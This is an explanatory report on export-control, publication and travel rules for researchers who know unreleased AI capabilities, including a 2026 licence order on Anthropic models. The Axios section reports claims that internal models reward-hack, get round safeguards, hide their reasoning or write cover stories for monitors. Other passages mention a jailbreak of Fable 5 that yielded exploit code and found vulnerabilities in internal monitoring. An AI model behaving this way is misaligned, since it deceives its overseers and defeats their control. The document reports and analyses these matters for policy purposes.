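# Publication and travel restrictions on researchers who know AI capability levels

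## Who is restricted, and what they know

Publication and travel restrictions limit what people with inside knowledge of unreleased AI systems may publish, present at conferences or tell colleagues abroad, and in some cases which countries they may leave or enter. Governments impose some of these rules through export law, visas and state approval for travel, and employers impose others, mostly through confidentiality agreements and by requiring staff to clear papers with the company before publishing. The rules apply to researchers, engineers and safety testers at a small number of AI companies, and to some outsiders who get early access from those companies. These people know the capability level of systems the public has never used, meaning what tests or use have shown the systems can do. Many of them also know how their company built the systems.

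### Why insiders know more than the public

AI companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release. At the time, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad and was not going to release it for months. Part of such a delay is for safety testing. The rest is for commercial reasons, because a model that can write code and run experiments speeds up its owner's research, and selling access would give competitors the same help. The report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that competition may lead companies to release less.

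Developers withhold some models from the public. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later it announced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results, that it would not make the model generally available, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Only a small group of partner organisations received access, for defensive work. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

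Even after a model is released, staff know things about it that customers don't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own research. Employees who have worked with one know how the model behaves without refusals. Kwon and Casper also note that a product on the market generates user reports, independent research, press coverage and attention from competitors. Internal use generates none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Even the number of people with inside knowledge is hard to determine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose approximately how many employees have access.

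### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published the fullest account so far of what these insiders think, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, that these models are difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

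They gave two technical reasons. First, developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for passing tests. Stronger models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models, according to the sources, sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

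Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarised a third option, which is to keep the strongest models in house and sell limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders cannot judge the scale of the danger while the models' properties stay undisclosed. Parts of the account have outside support. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that the communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, said they had verified it, which supports the claim about capability. The best public evidence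 on control is the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which Mills attributes to unreleased models. Only the anonymous sources support the claim about hidden reasoning in the newest systems.

Exame noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, correctly, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

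Insiders also leave things unsaid for reasons other than formal rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September that executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, lifting every restriction would close only part of the gap between what these people believe and what they tell the public.

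### Four kinds of knowledge

An insider may have any of four kinds of knowledge: capability levels, methods, model weights, and records of failures and incidents. Methods are the know-how for building a system, which covers its architecture, training recipe, data and code. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Records of failures and incidents include logs of a model breaking its instructions and notes on which safeguards failed a test.

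The table shows what two kinds of recipient, rivals and overseers, could do with each. A rival is a competing company or country. An overseer is anyone who checks on developers, whether a regulator, legislator, outside evaluator, court or member of the public.

| Kind of knowledge | Use to a rival | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Learn that a goal is reachable; see how far behind it stands | Judge how dangerous a system is and how fast the company is advancing |
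| Methods | Copy the recipe and skip failed experiments | Check whether the way of training creates risks |
| Model weights | Run the model at once; try to strip out its safeguards | Test the model without relying on the company's results |
| Records of failures and incidents | Avoid the same mistakes; look for ways round the safeguards | Find out whether the company can control the model |

Charnock and colleagues argue that an overseer can use scores on tests of research ability to tell when a model has jumped ahead in a dangerous field. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models also gives some indication of how far it has automated its own research. But a competitor can use the same figure to infer the company's strategy, and may speed up its own programme in response. They propose giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted third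 parties the detail.

The danger from rivals is much greater for methods and weights. Delaney and Acharya recount that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Stolen weights would be worth even more, because the thief avoids the cost of training, which they put at close to $1 billion for a frontier model. They add that a country trying to catch up would have to steal internal models, because released models are already months old.

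Weights also differ from methods, capability levels and failures, which a researcher can reveal in conversation. A large model has many billions of weights, too many to memorize, so they leave a company over a network or on a storage device. Protecting them is mainly a job for computer security, and rules about papers and conferences do little to help.

Staff may for a time be the only people with records of a model's failures. Before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of its behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Until Anthropic published an account in April, an outside regulator could have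 learned of this behaviour only from the company or someone who worked there.

An overseer with access to such material can use it to find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker could use a list of those vulnerabilities to evade the monitoring.

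### Knowing that it works, and knowing how

The Mythos Preview system card shows how separate the first two kinds can be. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, but said far less about how it built the model. The passage on training mentions a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by some filtering and further training to shape the model's behaviour. That description would fit almost any modern language model, so an engineer at a rival company could not use it to build Mythos Preview.

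She would still have learned that a language model could do this kind of work unaided. Before April 2026, her employer might have doubted this and hesitated to spend heavily on finding out. Knowing that it was possible wouldn't shorten any particular experiment, but it would help a rival decide which experiments were worth paying for.

It is hard to say how much time this saved. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios that he expected other companies to release models with similar powers within six to 18 months. But OpenAI and others were already working on such models, so we can't tell from his forecast what the disclosure added. Graham also said the reason for speaking openly was that the people who defend computer systems needed to know what was coming. The same statement encouraged rivals, and no wording would have reached only the defenders.

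OpenAI faced this trade-off in November. Companies usually guard figures on how well their models predict text as trade secrets, but Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* listed scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and around 0.76 at the point where models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Lower scores are better.

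A rival cannot simply take 0.76 as its target, because OpenAI measured the scores on a private sample of its own code. The shape of the curve may reveal more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read it as showing that OpenAI's pretraining, the initial training on large bodies of text, improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then sharply, and further with an internal model not yet released. If he is right, competitors have a hint about where to invest. The measurement would then reveal a little about methods as well as capability, so a rule that permits disclosing capability but forbids disclosing methods would be hard to apply to it.

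### Where a restriction can act

Suppose a foreign researcher at a US company has tested an internal model and wants to describe the results at a conference abroad.

A researcher's employer can insist on approving her paper before publication, and a government agency can demand to read it if a contract, a security clearance or a statute gives it that power. Presentations are controlled separately, since slides and answers to questions may go beyond the printed text. Her confidentiality agreement also covers ordinary talk with colleagues, and export law may too. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, known as a deemed export, even within the United States.

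A researcher travelling to a conference abroad may need her employer's consent to leave and, in some countries, exit permission from the state, which China requires of some AI researchers. She may also need a visa to enter the host country and another to return.

Governments could add further restrictions through security clearances. Delaney and Acharya suggest that clearances might be appropriate for key staff at companies whose models matter to national security. A clearance normally imposes duties concerning both foreign travel and publication.

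Publication review can be more selective than a travel restriction. A reviewer can remove the training recipe from a paper and leave the test results in, but a border official can't separate what a researcher knows in this way. A rule that stops her from taking methods to a rival also stops her from taking a warning to a foreign regulator.

### Two claims to test

The case for these restrictions is that they protect a capability lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in reaching a given capability level. Such leads can be short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A restriction protects a lead only if it keeps a rival from getting something it needs and would otherwise have received. A researcher's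 silence does little to hold back a rival that would have made the same discovery a month later, or that can break into the developer's network.

The case against the restrictions is that they withhold information overseers need. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). This objection holds only if the restrictions on employees are what keep overseers uninformed. The reason may instead be that the law requires companies to disclose very little. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the US federal government required no transparency in April, and letting every researcher travel freely would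 not have changed that.

Delaney and Acharya hold versions of both claims. They want internal models better protected from thieves and foreign powers, and they describe policymakers as "flying blind" about those same models. These views are consistent because a rule can in principle let regulators have information while keeping it from rivals.

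## Export-control law on sharing technical knowledge

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. A researcher who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR.

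The scope of the EAR and the definition of an export are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*. To work out whether a researcher can tell a foreign colleague something, a lawyer would ask:

1. Is the information "technology"?
2. Is that technology on the government's control list?
3. Would the researcher release it, by showing, saying or sending it?
4. Who would receive it, and to which country does the law assign that person?
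5. Does an exclusion or a licence exception apply?

Under section 736.1 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, a researcher may share technical knowledge without a licence unless another provision expressly requires one.

### Technology and the control list

Part 772 of the EAR defines "technology", broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Information that doesn't meet this definition is not subject to the EAR, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in a note to section 734.3.

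Much of what insiders know about capability levels therefore falls outside the EAR. If a researcher mentions that an unreleased model solved nine out of ten problems in a mathematics test, nobody can use that information to build or run the model. The information probably isn't "technology" as the EAR defines it, in which case BIS can't restrict whom she tells. Her employer may still forbid the disclosure by contract.

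Methods are different, because engineers need them to build models. Even so, technology can be "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it, without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends mostly on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS gives the label EAR99 to everything under its authority that is not on the list. Exporters can usually send EAR99 technology abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries or barred recipients, or for weapons programmes.

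The list has entries for encryption and for making advanced chips, among many others, but it doesn't appear to have one for the training recipe of a general-purpose language model. BIS could add one fairly quickly, since it keeps a temporary series of codes for items it wants to control while it decides how to classify them. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is-informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

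### The 2025 control on model weights

For a while, the export-control list included model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an entry for them, ECCN 4E091, as part of its *AI Diffusion Rule*. The entry covered unpublished weights for models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

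The control also applied outside the United States. If a foreign company trained a model of this size in a data centre that used controlled US chips, the EAR covered the weights wherever the company wanted to send them. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not change this.

BIS never enforced any of this. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that date the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. A press release can't repeal a regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter a year later. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. So for about eighteen months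 US law required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, while the officials responsible were under orders not to enforce that requirement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the formal repeal on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout because of an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms this and adds that the rule also removed the provision on foreign-made weights. The repeal is already in force, although BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

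The new rule requires data centres abroad to get a licence if they use advanced US chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Earlier BIS guidance had treated renting out computing power as outside the EAR because the provider doesn't transfer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The administration has thus dropped a control on finished models and added one on the computing power used to make them. The change places no new limits on researchers' conversations unless they concern the chips themselves.

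Unlisted weights that a company keeps secret are most likely EAR99, so the EAR's rules on embargoes and weapons programmes still apply.

### What counts as a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security recognises two ways to release technology. One is "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals the technology. The other is "oral or written exchanges with a foreign person", in the United States or abroad. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee.

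A deemed export happens when someone shares technology or source code with a foreign person who is in the United States. Sharing object code there doesn't count. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that the computer runs. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If she holds a US green card, she is not a foreign person, and telling her anything requires no licence under the EAR.

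Deemed exports can happen during ordinary work, such as when an engineer explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard or asks one to review controlled source code. No one has to send a file or leave the building. Companies that handle a lot of listed technology often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what.

BIS does not count a transfer between two people in the United States as an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. An employee of an AI company can therefore describe any method, however sensitive, to a federal regulator or congressional investigator who is a US citizen without breaching the EAR. If she stays silent, it must be for another reason, perhaps her contract. A foreign regulator is a foreign person, so whether the EAR restricts what she tells him depends on the information she wants to share.

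### Crossing a border

Suppose the same employee flies to a conference in Singapore, knowing in detail how her company trains its models. Nothing in Part 734 makes the flight itself a release, although BIS defines an export to include the "taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner", which might seem to cover her memory if read very literally. A foreign person receives technology only by seeing, hearing or reading it, and her flight alone doesn't reveal it to anyone.

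A researcher traveling abroad can make an export through what she does after landing. Advising a Singaporean company on a controlled process, even without notes, is an oral exchange with a foreign person, and so is answering a question about it over dinner. Whether a talk is an export depends on the audience. Material that she distributes without limit at a conference open to the interested public counts as published, but an invitation-only workshop doesn't meet that description.

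A researcher who travels abroad runs more risk from the files on her laptop than from what she remembers. If any of the files are controlled, she exports them by carrying them out of the country, even if she never opens them. BIS makes an exception for unclassified files protected by strong end-to-end encryption, provided that nobody intentionally stores them in a country under a US arms embargo. China is under one, so the exception doesn't cover files she means to keep on a laptop there. Even where the exception applies, she releases the technology if she opens a file on her screen and a foreign colleague can read it there.

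Similarly, someone who shares a password knowing that the recipient will use it to access technology he has no licence for needs the same authorisation as for sharing the technology itself. Otherwise, people could send an encrypted file without authorisation and the key afterwards.

### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR do not cover anything already available to the public, except some encryption software and files that let a machine make a gun. It doesn't matter whether the information is in a library, available by subscription or on a website. BIS applies the same exclusion to unpublished manuscripts that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as she intends the contents to become public if the manuscript is accepted.

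Foreign students and staff take part in the months of work before a paper is drafted, and if every discussion were a possible deemed export, many university laboratories could hardly function. The fundamental research exclusion addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose results researchers normally publish and share widely in their field, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies even if no journal ever accepts the paper.

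The exclusion covers the results but not everything used to produce them. Controlled data from a sponsor stay controlled, as the University of Hawaii warns its researchers. Equipment also stays controlled.

### How researchers lose the exclusion

The exclusion depends on being free to publish. If an AI company funds a university team's research on training methods under a contract that lets the company veto papers, the team can no longer say that it intends to publish. Its unpublished methods then come under the EAR, even if the company never uses its veto. If any of those methods are on the control list, the team needs a licence to discuss them with its foreign members.

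The Bureau of Industry and Security allows some reviews before publication. A sponsor can check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A review to protect patent rights is also allowed if it delays publication only temporarily. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can use their institution's own review system without losing the exclusion.

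Rules about who may join a project can have the same effect as a veto. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A laboratory that keeps foreigners off a project to avoid breaking export-control rules may therefore make the project subject to those rules.

The loss isn't always permanent. Once the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them, the results qualify again.

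Research inside an AI company usually doesn't qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. BIS accepts that a company team could qualify if it was free to publish, but results become subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep them proprietary, as companies normally do with the training recipe of a commercial model. If OpenAI published its whole recipe, anyone could read it and no one would need a licence, but if one of its engineers explained the recipe privately to a foreign colleague, the EAR would apply. This is the wrong way round for protecting a capability lead, because publishing the recipe online would make it available to every rival at once.

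The rule makes more sense as a way of keeping the government out of scientific publishing. It fits a long-standing federal policy, which UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* quotes, that if the government wants to control federally funded basic research, it should classify it. In practice, though, the rule means export law protects AI methods only as long as their owners want to keep them secret.

Under the EAR, BIS licence exceptions let exporters release certain listed technology without a separate application if they meet set conditions. One exception, TSR, requires a written assurance from the recipient. The technology stays under the EAR, so the recipient can't pass it on freely.

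### Military technology

Weapons come under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. These cover items on the US Munitions List and the related know-how, known under the ITAR as technical data. The EAR does not apply to items that the State Department controls exclusively. The ITAR also cover "defense services", so a researcher may need approval to help a foreign client with a weapon as well as to hand over documents about it.

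Most chatbots and coding assistants are not on the Munitions List. An AI company is more likely to fall under the ITAR when it adapts a model for a missile or a military drone. If it isn't sure which rules apply, it can ask the State Department for a formal decision.

The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than the one in the EAR. University guidance describes it as covering work at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, which AI companies are not. Under the wording that Oklahoma State University quotes, university research also loses the exclusion if the researchers accept "other restrictions on the publication" of their results. Unlike the EAR, that wording does not list acceptable reviews. A contract clause that is harmless for a civilian project might therefore be a problem for a military one.

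### Four things a researcher might say

In a hypothetical case, a US citizen at an AI company in San Francisco sits next to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and BIS has sent their employer no special letter. Anything she tells him that counts as a release of technology is a deemed export to China.

A researcher might tell someone that a new model completes 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks. That score doesn't enable the listener to develop, produce or use anything, so it is very unlikely to count as technology under export-control law, and no further analysis is needed. The same applies if the listener is a reporter in London or a regulator in Brussels. If the researcher also explained which change in training had raised the score from 60 per cent, she would be sharing information about methods.

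A researcher who explains a secret training recipe to someone is releasing technology. Because the recipe is secret, it is neither published nor the product of fundamental research, so whether she needs a licence depends on the control list. The list has no entry for such recipes, so the recipe is EAR99 and she can probably share it without a licence, unless the recipient is barred or works for a weapons programme. The leading AI companies protect their methods mostly through their own confidentiality rules, rather than through export law. The answer would change if the recipe included listed technology, such as the design of an advanced chip.

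Model weights are harder to classify. The 2025 entry, 4E091, treated them as technology, but it is no longer in force. Weights look more like object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. Giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export. Whether weights count as technology or object code, a researcher probably doesn't need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague in the same US office. Emailing them to that colleague in Beijing would be an actual export, and a lawyer would want to know how the colleague planned to use them. Weights that the company had already put online for anyone to download would be outside the EAR.

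Companies test whether their models can help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and the output of these tests needs the most care. A bare result, such as the model passing seven tests out of ten, is like any other benchmark score. But if a transcript contains working instructions for producing a dangerous agent, those instructions may be technology for a listed item, and it makes no difference that a machine wrote them. Nuclear content could also fall under the Department of Energy's own export rules, and some weapons designs would fall under the ITAR.

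If a model's instructions only repeat what is already in the scientific literature, they are published information and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover them. But a model can also combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and it is doubtful that the exclusion for published information covers that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) separately restricts what US persons anywhere in the world may do to support programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

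These transcripts are also what an overseer would most want to see. A foreign government's testers can be told that a model passed a test of dangerous capabilities, but they have to read the model's instructions to judge whether those would work. Under the EAR, an AI company may need a licence to share the transcripts with a foreign overseer.

### Offices outside the United States

US-origin technology remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations after it leaves the country. If a US company's London office shows it to a Chinese employee, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as a deemed re-export to China.

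BIS lets a foreign office that is authorised to hold the technology share it with a foreign employee if the company could have sent it to the employee's own country without a licence or under a licence exception. The office can also generally share it with regular employees who are nationals only of certain favoured countries. For other regular employees, one option is for the office to have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. The office must keep the screening records for at least five years. BIS states that nationality does not in itself bar an employee from access, but it presumes that someone with such contacts raises a risk of diversion.

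The office must also comply with the law of the country where it is. Under section 734.12 of the EAR, following the EAR does not excuse anyone from foreign rules, so a researcher abroad may need permission from two governments to share the same work.

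## The 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models and foreign staff at US laboratories

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the EAR to stop foreigners, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models. The order lasted 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described it as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

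### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company put strong safeguards against hacking on Fable 5 and offered it to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

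The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

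On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg published this wording, and News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprinted it. The requirement also covered deemed exports, so an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa lost access, as did customers in Paris. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

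Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. That night, the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and described the flaws found as minor and already known. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

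In the wording Bloomberg published, the order covered the models but not information about them. An American employee could apparently still have told a foreign colleague how Mythos 5 scored on a test, as long as he didn't let her run the model. She would also have kept whatever she already knew about how the company built it. The order therefore did very little to keep methods from foreigners, though it did stop some researchers from studying the models.

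Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again without a licence, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for which they still needed one.

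The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Some of this continued earlier work, but federal evaluators should see more than before.

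### How serious was the danger?

Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. It reported that several less capable models could find all of them, and that every model it tested, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If that is right, whatever the order kept from foreign attackers was available to them elsewhere.

The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outside experts support it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories used other models for the same work.

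Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though CAISI may have considered the safeguards strong in general and still worried about this particular gap.

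### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

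Both powers depend on the model being something the EAR covers. The EAR's definition of technology requires that it be needed to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified such an item for the models. The definition lists "models" among its examples, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

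A better argument is that some of a model's answers are technology. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack using equipment or software that the EAR controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs. An answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. So this argument might justify blocking certain answers, which Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to do. It would support a ban on the whole model only if the safeguards were failing badly, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

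### Whether using a model is an export

A customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. BIS has long treated this kind of remote use as a service. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on when giving foreigners access to cloud software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have this power.

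The government's most likely reply is that giving access to a model amounts to handing over technology if enough of its answers let someone reproduce much of its ability. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the EAR doesn't treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code, slowly and imperfectly. The comparison seems legally sound, even if distillation is a bigger practical problem than reverse engineering ever was.

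The case for the order is stronger for employees who handle weights directly. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both describe weights as the part of a model that best fits the definition of technology. But if a court treated weights as object code, which they resemble, the order's legal basis would be weak even for insiders working in the United States.

The Biden-era control list entry for model weights was still legally in force in June 2026, and Commerce could have started enforcing it. The essay is therefore mistaken in adding that Commerce probably couldn't have used the list instead because the administration had rescinded the entry in May 2025. However, the entry covered only weights, so enforcing it wouldn't have stopped foreign customers from typing prompts.

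### A rule about spies applied to everyone

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in named countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to all foreign persons, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent.

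The order's breadth makes it harder to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could get around a ban limited to a handful of countries by opening an account through a company in Toronto. That reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's own staff, because the company knows who they are and can control what each of them may open. Lutnick himself exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told the July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. He was describing how BIS sends is-informed letters in general. His account may be right for section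 744.22(b), but it doesn't obviously settle whether the department also had to follow the separate procedure in section 4817.

### The lawsuit that ended early

A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded the export-control statute. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from this kind of control.

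Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers confirmed on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether a model is technology or whether using one is an export. Anthropic never challenged the order in court, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating. That is probably good advice for any one company, but it also lets the government keep using a legally doubtful power, because the companies with the most at stake have good reason not to test it in court.

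### Further threats

Officials have been open about the licence order's value as leverage. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said he expected more rules on releases.

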